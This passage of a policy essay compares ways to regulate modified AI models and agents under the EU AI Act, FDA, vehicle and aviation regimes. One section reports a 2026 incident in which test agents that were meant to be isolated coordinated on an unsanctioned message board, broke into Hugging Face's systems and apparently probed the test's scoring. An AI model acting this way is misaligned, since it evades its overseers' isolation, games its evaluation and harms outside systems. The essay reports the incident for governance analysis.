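Regulators who wanted to include an agent's scaffold could compare the whole agent before and after a change. CAPA would be awkward for this because it works best on multiple-choice questions, and nobody has tested its extension to open-ended answers. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and two good solutions may have little in common.

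### Rules for downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses a broader idea of modification. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another party's foundation model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other techniques, which would include the bank that builds a loan agent on Claude. The paper describes this group as large and varied. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023.

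They compare three policies:

- **Regulate downstream developers directly.** A regulator could act against whoever made a dangerous change. But it would have far more companies to supervise, and some of them would know too little about the underlying model to find the risks.
- **Make the original developers manage the risk.** They could vet customers, monitor fine-tuning, restrict some modifications and leave a safety margin for others. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but developers might ban useful changes or store customers' conversations for long periods. A company could also get around the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.
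- **Rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.** Neither brings more companies under regulation. But liability applies only after someone has suffered harm, and the victim may struggle to prove which developer was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and making any duties on original developers cover downstream changes. They would have governments regulate downstream developers directly only if evidence of harm justified it. In March 2025 they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm, perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a modification.

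They also sketch a test for regulating modifiers directly, which applies only if the original model is already regulated. The modifier then has duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or has other reasons to believe the risk could be unacceptable. These reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement on tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register and show either that its change leaves the risk acceptable or that it has added adequate protections.

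The table compares this test with the other two approaches for a model that has systemic risk.

| Change | One-third rule | Capability profiles | Test by Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold that makes the model much better at hacking | No new provider | Outside the comparison unless regulators include system components | Duties if the maker has reason to believe the risk is unacceptable |
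| Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute to remove safeguards | No new provider | Probably little difference | Duties |
| Similar fine-tuning on harmless data that weakens safeguards by accident | No new provider | Probably little difference | Duties only if the modifier has reason to suspect it |
| Continued training with 40% of the original compute | New provider | Probably a large difference | Probably duties, because of the compute |

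The third row is a real possibility. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened models' safeguards. A legal test based on what the modifier knows gives careless companies a reason not to check. A regulator could reduce this problem by making everyone who modifies a model with systemic risk rerun a short set of safety tests, which would cost much less than a full assessment.

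### When the weights are public

A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the training data, refuse a job or close a customer's account. If it publishes the weights, it cannot see what people do with their copies or undo any changes. Williams and colleagues note that many of the duties they consider for original developers would be impractical for open models.

Contracts do not help much either. Under the Act, a free and open-source licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. But Orrick warns that reporting and audit terms that work for commercial customers could put the open-source exemption at risk. Even a permitted ban on weapons research would be hard to enforce against someone who runs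 a modified copy at home.

The exemption for openly released models applies only to those without systemic risk. Their providers don't have to prepare technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A modifier that crossed the one-third threshold could use the same exemption if it released its own version openly. It would then need only a copyright policy and a data summary, both limited to the data it had added.

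The Commission justifies the duties on those who make large changes to models with systemic risk partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. If the weights are public, it has to do so before release, as OpenAI tried to do by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can set a reliable limit in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. A developer can test how dangerous the model becomes with the methods it tries, but not how dangerous someone will make it with better methods a year later.

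Someone who modifies public weights can inspect the whole model, test it without restrictions and compare it with the original, so they can often assess the result better than a customer who fine-tunes through an API. Yet the model rules don't require modifiers below the one-third threshold to do any of this. A new duty would mainly affect companies that release modified models openly under their own names, and would do little to stop someone who removes the safeguards and shares the result anonymously.

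### Is the threshold too high?

The best argument for a high threshold is that companies can tell in advance whether the rule applies to them. They can calculate the compute for a planned training run without hiring evaluators or guessing what a regulator will consider significant. The European Commission says its approach lets "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without an excessive burden. That matters most for small firms, since compliance takes up a larger share of their budgets. Most modifications also seem unlikely to create serious risks. For example, a start-up that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its own products probably has nothing useful to report to the AI Office.

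But the threshold measures how much compute a modifier used, and Toolformer showed that large gains can take little compute. A company near the limit can also stop just below it or, as Williams and colleagues point out, restructure its training to use less compute. Distillation creates a gap here, as it does in California, because the Commission does not count the larger model's training compute. Hacker and Holweg would presume that a model distilled from one above a threshold has inherited its capabilities, unless evidence shows otherwise.

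The rule also treats companies that use the same amount of compute very differently. A company that trains a new general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations faces the presumption of systemic risk and the duties that follow. A company that uses the same amount to improve someone else's model, originally trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, will probably end up with a more capable model. But it does not become a provider under the one-third rule, because it has used only 25% of the original compute.

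Compute is a more reasonable guide for some of a provider's duties than for others. A modifier that uses a third of the original compute has probably added a great deal of data, so it makes sense to ask for a summary of that data and a copyright policy, whereas one that uses a few thousand examples has little to document. Compute is a much weaker guide to systemic risk, because very little training is needed to remove a safeguard or improve one dangerous skill.

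The Commission could therefore keep the one-third rule for documentation and copyright, and add a separate trigger for models with systemic risk. Anyone who modified such a model would become a provider if they knowingly removed important safeguards or if tests showed a marked gain on dangerous tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning by small firms would stay outside the rules. The Commission could make this change by revising its guidelines, but extending the trigger to scaffolds would be harder, since the Act refers to modifying or fine-tuning models. Someone who built a scaffold that made a model much better at hacking would still be subject only to the system rules, which place few duties on coding agents.

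## Could later changes be approved in advance, as for medical devices and vehicles?

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually has to follow the EU's rules for AI systems. Under these rules, a provider may not have to reassess a high-risk system that changes only in ways the provider planned from the start. American regulators already approve planned changes to medical software in advance. This method could suit an agent with one narrow job, such as assessing loans, but it suits the general-purpose model inside that agent much less well.

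### Planned and unplanned changes in the EU AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes into use, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, using the bank's loan agent to screen job applicants would alter its purpose. A new source of credit data that made the agent less accurate could affect compliance.

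Recital 128 is broader because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and its examples are a new operating system or software architecture. On that wording, a new scaffold could count as a substantial modification even if no one has shown that it made the agent worse.

The system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using it. Article 43(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. An agent that saves notes from earlier cases might qualify. Connecting a new tool involves no learning, so a bank that did this would have to rely on Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes to any kind of system from the definition of substantial modification.

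The Act does not specify how precise the plan must be, so a bank might write "newer versions of Claude" and argue that it had foreseen every future upgrade. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

Article 25 determines who becomes responsible when someone other than the provider makes a change. A company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

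- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that used a general office assistant to rank job applicants would therefore become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The original provider would no longer be responsible for that particular system. That provider would still have to give the employer information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

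These rules are harder to apply when the model's developer makes the change. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that a developer can change how a medical system behaves by retraining its model, even though the hospital using it has done nothing. The same could happen to the bank. Article 3(23) refers to a change to the system without specifying who makes it, so the bank might need a new assessment because of an update it did not choose.

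In every case, the provider must show that the system still complies. Since the bank assesses its own agent, no outsider has to approve its list of planned changes. A national authority could examine the list later, but by then the agent may have been assessing applicants for months.

### Medical software

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without further authorisation.

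The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that the agency reissued in August 2025, describes a plan with three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for managing data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests control those risks.

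The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. The device must keep its intended use. In general, the maker should not plan to extend it to new conditions or patient groups, because the FDA would find it hard to judge its safety for them in advance. The agency will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that makers limit what the automatic updates can change.

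If an update fails its tests, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Significant changes outside the plan, and most changes to the plan itself, probably need a new submission. The FDA can seize devices or seek an injunction when a maker departs from its plan. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024 had a plan, and more than half of those 28 were in radiology.

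Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses lung scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a November 2025 clearance letter, the FDA (2025) accepted a plan that lets Imvaria alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung function, provided the lung scans remain an input. Altering the architecture is a large change, comparable to replacing the underlying model in an agent. The FDA could accept it because the device's purpose stays the same and Imvaria must repeat the kind of statistical tests it used for the original.

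In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Imvaria, tested one such update by running the old and new versions on scans from the same 300 patients. The new version identified 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. These improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. But to pass, the update only had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, and it passed easily.

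An update that found slightly fewer cases could also have passed. If three updates in a row each lost 3 percentage points, the share of cases found would fall from 41% to 32%. The protocol limits this decline by also requiring every update to meet the original device's minimum standards. The update's results must show with statistical confidence that it finds more than 30% of cases and correctly rules out the disease in more than 80% of patients who don't have it.

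Under this system, the maker produces the evidence that each change is safe. The FDA reviews the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks in advance, but does not check each test result before the change is released.

### Vehicle software

Carmakers also change their products after sale, often wirelessly. In most countries outside North America, an authority approves a type of vehicle, and the maker then builds many copies. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN body that sets international vehicle rules, adds a second approval for types that can receive software updates. The maker must obtain a certificate that it has a sound system for managing updates.

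For every update, the maker records the update's purpose, which vehicle functions it might affect, whether any of those functions are part of the approval, and whether the vehicle still meets the requirements. The maker must confirm that it has tested the update and will install it safely, and consider whether the original test results still cover the changed vehicle. A new music app would probably leave those results valid, but new braking software might not. If an update affects the approval, the maker has to go back to the authority.

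Under the regulation, the authority approves the maker's process for deciding which changes need approval, rather than a list of future changes as in the FDA's plans. The maker decides first and keeps the records, and the authority then assesses the changes the maker submits.

*Software Update Management Systems*, a guide from the testing company UL Solutions, explains that carmakers also use an identifier called an RXSWIN for software relevant to a vehicle's approval. If the vehicle does not store this number, the maker must declare the software versions to the authority, and an inspector must be able to read them through a standard port. A similar identifier for agents would help with silent updates. If every answer came with an identifier for the model version, scaffold and system prompt, the bank could detect an update before its loan decisions changed.

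### Engines, aircraft and alterations

Aviation has long had separate approvals for a component and for the product that contains it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one type certificate for an engine design and another for an aircraft design. The engine's maker must supply installation instructions and operating limits. The aircraft's maker must then show that the engine works safely in that aircraft, even though the engine already has its own certificate.

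Boeing's 737 MAX had a problem that testing the engine alone could not have revealed, which shows why the combination matters. Its new engines had their own certificate, but they were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software to compensate. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered that software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

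Part 21 of the FAA's regulations also covers later alterations by other companies. For example, a firm that wants to fit satellite internet antennas to an airliner generally needs a supplemental type certificate if this is a major change to the design. The firm must satisfy the FAA that the altered aircraft still meets the safety standards. The aircraft's original maker can amend its own certificate instead. A change so extensive that the whole design needs investigating again requires a new type certificate. For minor changes, the FAA can accept a company's own approval method, much as vehicle authorities rely on a carmaker's process.

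| Regime | What an authority reviews in advance | Who must show that a change is safe | What needs a new approval or assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, credit systems | Nothing | The system's provider | Substantial modifications, which the provider assesses itself |
| FDA change control plans | The planned changes, tests and pass marks | The device's maker | Significant changes outside the plan, and most changes to the plan |
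| UN Regulation No 156 | The vehicle type and the maker's update process | The vehicle's maker | Updates that affect the vehicle's approval |
| US aviation | The engine and aircraft designs | Whoever wants to make the change | Major design changes |

### A declared range for a loan agent

A bank could adapt the FDA's approach by declaring a range of configurations when it first assesses its agent. A change inside the range would need only a test that the bank had specified in advance, while a change outside it would need a new assessment. A short version might look like this:

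| Element | Allowed after passing the agreed test | Requires a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Personal loans up to €50,000 | Mortgages, business loans or any other use |
| Model | A named version of Claude, or a later version from the same developer | Another developer's model, or any fine-tuning |
| Scaffold | New versions that keep the same logs and approval steps | One that starts helper agents |
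| Tools | Reading the application, checking credit records, calculating affordability | Any tool that sends money, changes records or searches the open web |
| Permissions | Recommending a decision to a member of staff | Approving or refusing a loan without staff |
| Memory | Instructions that named staff have approved | Notes that the agent saves about applicants |
| Inference budget | Up to 200,000 tokens and one attempt per application | A higher limit or repeated attempts |

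The test might use 2,000 past applications that the bank has kept out of the agent's instructions and examples. The new configuration's error rate must be no more than 1 percentage point above that of the originally assessed version, both overall and for each large group of applicants. It must also never try to use a forbidden tool. If it fails, the bank keeps the old configuration. Comparing every version with the original, rather than with the previous one, stops small increases in errors from adding up.

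Even this small range contains 36 configurations, from three model versions, four combinations of tools and three token limits. The bank could not safely test only the largest and smallest settings, because parts of an agent interact and more effort does not always raise the score. But it can test each configuration just before using it, as Imvaria did with its update, instead of testing all 36 at the start.

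The limits also need enforcement. The model might not follow a line in the system prompt that forbids payments, but software outside the model can block a payment regardless of the model's output. Token limits and a fixed list of tools are easy to enforce in the same way. Nannini and colleagues list enforcing privilege restrictions outside the model among the main cybersecurity problems that agent providers have to solve.

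### Testing a change instead of predicting its effect

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to limit in advance how far fine-tuning changes a model, because nobody can be sure what a deep-learning model will learn from new data before seeing it. This is a serious objection to a plan that allows changes without further tests, but less so to the FDA's approach. Imvaria had to build the new version, test it and discard it if it failed, but did not have to predict how a new architecture would behave. A bank could likewise test a newer version of Claude and reject it if it failed.

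The objection is stronger when an agent changes while it is working. If the agent saves notes after every application, it changes slightly each time, and no one can run 2,000 test cases between applicants. The bank could leave such memory out of its range, as in the example, or test the agent at regular intervals and erase the notes if its performance declines. With the second option, some applicants would still deal with a version of the agent that no one had tested.

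Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion about the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to add change control plans to the EU's medical device law, which legislators were still considering in August 2026. They welcome the plans but say that these would cover only changes the maker can anticipate, not open-ended adaptation, such as a diagnostic model that keeps learning or an agent that consults a database whose contents change. American experience also suggests that a plan's flexibility depends on how much the regulator will accept.

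A test after each change is useful only if the answers it treats as correct are reliable. In the Fibresolve study, surgical tissue samples were available for 94.7% of patients, so the researchers had strong evidence of who had the disease. A bank knows which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. It could test whether a new configuration agrees with experienced loan officers, but the agent would then also score well for copying their mistakes.

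### When there is no intended purpose

The FDA's plans depend on a device keeping its intended use. As Pacchiardi and colleagues note, general-purpose models have no intended purpose, so the AI Act's definition of substantial modification doesn't directly apply to them. A test set for loan decisions can cover most of what the loan agent should do, but no comparable set covers everything people do with Claude. A broad agent such as Claude Code falls between these cases. Its developer could write a range for ordinary programming, but the same tools let it attack a network.

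Medical plans also treat better performance as desirable, but in a general-purpose model it can increase systemic risk. An update that made a model much better at hacking would pass a test like Fibresolve's, which only checks for drops in performance. A range for a general-purpose model would therefore need upper limits as well. For instance, a developer could declare that it may change the scaffold, the tools and the token limit as long as the agent still fails most hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. The Code of Practice already lets developers choose their own trigger points for lighter evaluations, so a declared range could fit into that system.

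A range of changes approved in advance would cover only the dangers people thought of when they set it. An update could keep the model below the limit on hacking while making it better at something else dangerous that the developer had not tested. A plan for a general-purpose model can reduce repeated work on known risks, but it cannot replace the periodic full assessment.

### Changes by people the approver does not know

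The FDA and vehicle authorities deal mainly with makers that control their own updates, but an agent's maker has less control. The bank's range might allow a credit-checking tool from an outside company, and that company could later change what the tool returns without touching the bank's software. The bank can keep using the same versions, require notice of changes by contract, and rerun its test when notice arrives. But if Anthropic withdraws the version of Claude that the bank has tested, the bank must test another one or stop using the agent.

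Aviation handles unknown third parties by requiring each to seek its own approval. That works partly because aircraft are registered and inspected, and only authorised people may return them to service after major alterations. Article 25 applies a similar principle to high-risk AI by treating a company that substantially modifies a system as its provider. But a company can alter an agent in a few minutes by adding a plugin, and an inspector may never see the change. The principle is most useful for regulating businesses that an authority can identify, such as banks and employers.

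Even the original developer cannot enforce a declared range for a model with public weights, because anyone can download the weights and ignore the range. The developer can still publish the tools, budgets and kinds of fine-tuning it tested, and a careful company could use that list to see which further tests its own agent needs.

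## Should duties attach to weights, products, configurations or companies?

Developers cannot control or recall weights after publishing them, which is one reason to attach the main legal duties to the weights before release. But the weights alone do not determine what an agent can do, so other proposals attach the main duties to the product, each configuration or the company. Each of these units works well for some agents but does not cover others.

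### Weights

Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator that concentrates on weights has few companies to supervise. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the usual case for identifying those models by training compute. Compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, officials can measure and verify it fairly easily, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that governments could track who was gathering the resources for a large training run, roughly predict what it would produce and prepare for the risks. But Caputo also saw growing evidence that the era of ever larger pre-training runs was ending.

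Some faults are also easiest to fix in the weights. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that reproduces sensitive training data. The model's developer can reduce that tendency once for everyone. Otherwise, each company that builds an agent on the model needs its own safeguard.

The main objection is that users can add a great deal of capability after training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

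effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, and a user runs it with 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference compute. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations. The law still counts only 10^24, well below the EU and California thresholds. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula, because the gains depend on the task and many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point. AISI's later tests support this caution, since larger inference budgets helped greatly with hacking but hardly at all with medical questions.

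Legislators could also count inference compute towards the thresholds, but Ord thinks this would change the kind of rule they are applying. The existing thresholds are meant to pick out "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A threshold that included inference would depend on what each user did with the model, which nobody knows when the developer releases it.

Even training compute is becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, the compute used to generate training data, or learning a model might do after release. They also point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. The model beat many frontier models at maths and programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

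Supporters of model-based rules can reply that the threshold needs a better measure. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which would change as models improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models that have had the further training needed to benefit from heavy inference. Since nearly every frontier company soon adopted that kind of training, the lower threshold would probably be the one that usually applied, and it would cover many more developers.

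That leaves the argument that developers cannot recall published weights. Ord points out that when a model needs heavy inference, published or stolen weights are less useful, and so less dangerous, because whoever runs them has to pay for the computing power. This gives some protection against large-scale use but much less against a single attack, since AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average.

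### Products

The same model can draft a letter in one product and send money in another, so Nannini and colleagues base an agent's duties on its use rather than its design. The company that uses an agent often has the most control over that use. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that the company sets the agent's goals, surroundings and limits, and so is well placed to fit safeguards to the task. They wrote the paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft.

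A product rule works best when the product has a stable purpose. Meyers and colleagues expect a general-purpose agent to move in and out of the EU's high-risk categories as its tasks change. An office assistant might summarise a meeting in the morning and rank job applicants in the afternoon. If its maker designs it to comply at all times, the strict recruitment rules will in effect also govern the meeting notes.

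The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 move some way in that direction. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This makes it harder for a provider to avoid the rules by describing its product vaguely, but also encourages providers to forbid uses they could have made safe.

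Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if training has given a model a tendency to deceive, a bank that builds a loan agent on it will probably not be able to detect this, and may itself be the victim. They also think product rules can burden far more companies than model rules do. Texas House Bill 1709, for example, defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have had to assess the social media algorithm that chose who saw its job advertisement.

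The second complaint applies more to broad definitions than to product rules. Legislators could limit the duties to agents with specified powers, such as refusing a loan or moving money without human approval. The first complaint is harder to answer with product rules alone, so the model's developer needs duties of its own, as in the EU.

### Configurations

A capability score always measures a particular configuration. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 hard command-line tasks in one scaffold and 19 in another, and neither figure measures the weights alone. A law that required assessors to test the exact agent in use would therefore give them the most direct evidence.

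This view is more common among people who test models than among people who draft laws. METR's elicitation guidelines and AISI's experiments both treat the scaffold, tools and budget as part of what they measure. Among legal scholars, Gardhouse and colleagues come close to it. They argue that rules built around "artifacts" (separate models and systems) fail because an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. But they propose continuously monitoring how agents behave, not approving each configuration.

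An agent can have too many configurations to test each one. If it comes with three model versions, four scaffold versions, five effort levels and ten tools that a user can switch on or off, the tools alone allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, and the total is 3 × 4 × 5 × 1,024 = 61,440 configurations. At $1,000 each, about the price of a hundred of AISI's long hacking runs, testing them all would cost $61 million. The next software update would create thousands more. Meyers and colleagues note that in extreme cases a chain of AI services may exist only for one request, because the software chooses which services to call after the request arrives.

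A regulator can still use configurations in its rules without approving each one. It can require tests of a few strong configurations, allow changes within a declared range, and make companies record which configuration was running at any given time. Those records would be most useful after an accident, when an investigator needs to rebuild the agent that caused it.

### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI is more like banking than drug manufacturing, because the developer keeps changing, securing and monitoring what it sells. A drug company usually cannot make a medicine more dangerous after shipping it, so regulators can concentrate on the product. In banking, they supervise the company because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial service risky overnight.

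Supervising the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. If a law requires a report on each new model, someone has to decide whether a fine-tune, a new scaffold or a combination of two old models qualifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a large developer report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also report between those dates if it made a major decision likely to increase capability or the risk of severe harm. The duty would be the same whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

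Someone still has to decide which gains count as major, but that question is closer to what a regulator wants to know than whether an update should get a new name. The developer would have to test configurations to answer it.

Duties on companies can also cover dangers that arise when several models are used together. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own assessment even though the two could be dangerous together. Another example is a system that runs hundreds of small models in parallel, none of which exceeds a compute threshold.

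A company might divide its research among subsidiaries to avoid a trigger based on spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are candidates. Their sample trigger also covers only spending in the previous and current calendar years, so a developer could publish dangerous weights, cut its research budget and fall outside the law while people continued to use the model.

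Gardhouse and colleagues write that California and New York have moved the trigger from the technology towards the developer, and that this may miss highly capable agents from smaller organisations. California's trigger still depends partly on the technology, because it covers a company only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A trigger based only on spending would cover a large developer whose models were all efficient enough to stay below that threshold, but it would still miss small companies.

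Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread well beyond the largest developers. They argue that these developers would still need special supervision because the newest risks would probably appear there first. They admit that they don't have a very good answer for the remaining risks.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, criticises the duties that legislators have enacted. According to ARI, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. This is a serious criticism of laws that let companies write their own rules, but not of regulating companies in general, since the options Ball and Ramakrishnan list range from disclosure to independent auditors and constant inspection of the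 kind nuclear plants receive.

Lawfare, a legal publication, describes another option under consideration in the US executive branch. A self-regulatory organisation would make legally binding rules for all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal to that agency and then to the courts. The organisation's rules could change faster than a statute, but the companies it regulated might gain too much influence over them.

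### The same four cases

The table shows how duties attached to each unit would apply to two hypothetical agents and two real incidents.

| Case | Weights | Product | Configuration | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model in a strong third-party scaffold | No duty below the threshold | Duties only for listed uses | A test would show the added ability | No duty if both companies are small |
| Safe product on a dangerous model | Duties apply | The product passes | Passes as sold, may fail without safeguards | Duties apply if the developer is large |
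| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Could require changes to the model | The authority restricted the service | Filters could hide personal data but not remove it | Could govern future data collection |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Rules that start at release would not apply | There was no product | A test of one agent would miss the group | Duties could cover monitoring and the decision to stop |

Suppose a small developer trains a weak model with 10^24 operations, and an unrelated start-up puts it in a scaffold that makes it much better at hacking. The model is below the compute thresholds, neither company spends $1 billion on research, and the EU does not list programming as a high-risk use. Only a test of the finished agent would reveal the danger, and nobody has a clear duty to run one.

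The evidence on scaffolds suggests that a model that was already nearly dangerous is a more realistic concern than a very weak one, especially if its users have a large inference budget. In the command-line tests by Li and colleagues, even the best scaffold left the two weakest models below Claude Opus 5's worst result. Regulators could respond with a cheap screening test, run in a good scaffold, for models somewhat below the main threshold.

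Suppose a company sells a homework helper built on a model that could assist with a biological attack. The helper has strict filters and no risky tools, and it passes every product test. That result is correct for the helper, but it holds only while people cannot reach the model another way. A thief who copied the weights, or an employee with direct access, could use the model without the filters.

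The homework helper's maker can do nothing about this, because it probably has no access to the weights. The developer can secure them, restrict staff access and decide whether to publish them. A duty on the weights or the developer is therefore necessary here, and more testing of the helper would add very little.

Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI restored it after adding disclosures for users. Sun and colleagues point out that those remedies may not have addressed the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

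An order against the service let the authority act quickly within Italy, and the loss of Italian users gave OpenAI a reason to cooperate. Changing the weights could have required expensive retraining and would have affected users in every country. A filter on names would have changed what users saw without removing anything the model had learned.

Disclosure was at least a partial remedy if the harm was that people did not know how OpenAI used their data, but if the model unlawfully retained that data, a remedy would have had to address the weights. Sun and colleagues do not show how much personal data the model retained, so the case shows only that the order may not have fully addressed the harm.

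In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

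According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not intended to release the internal research model that played the broadest role in the incident, so a duty that began at release would have come too late. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model in the tests, so training compute would probably not have distinguished it either. The weights still mattered, because OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model.

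The configuration mattered too. The agents behind most of the activity used an unusually large amount of reasoning, and many were working on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

A standard test of one agent would not have shown what the group could do. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, and OpenAI reported that they had pooled computing power across separate tests. Assessing the danger would have required treating all the agents and their shared network as one configuration.

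The best evidence for placing duties on companies is that OpenAI had warnings weeks before the Hugging Face breach. An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents on the board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff decided the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of the agents' communication, and testing resumed after repairs.

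A law could require a developer to pass such warnings to a named person with authority to halt a test. This might have prevented the attack, although that person could also have misjudged the warning. After the attack, OpenAI changed its procedures and also isolated the internal model's weights, delayed training, restricted internet access and expanded its monitoring.

METR wants independent investigators to examine a similar range of causes after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what they would need to establish, including which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. In this case, one company held nearly all of that information. If the model, scaffold and tools had come from different companies, the investigators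 would have needed help from each.

### Duties that follow control

Since no single unit deals with all four cases, several proposals divide the duties. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which so many parties shape an agent that none of them has a complete view of its risks or full responsibility for them. The EU already assigns separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers, but it relies on each to pass information to the next. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a company at the end of this chain also needs the technical means to monitor and override an agent.

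Meyers and colleagues propose "value-chain neutrality", the principle that the law should not favour one way of dividing the work between companies without a good reason. The maker of a coding agent would not face lighter or heavier duties merely because it had also trained the model. Meyers and colleagues would still give one party the main responsibility before release, so that several companies do not repeat the same assessment. After release, every company would have to make sure that it and the others had the information they needed to comply with the law and deal with an incident.

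For the bank's loan agent, duties that follow control might look like this:

| Party | What it controls | A suitable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, weights and access through the API | Test the model in strong agents, secure it, and warn customers about changes |
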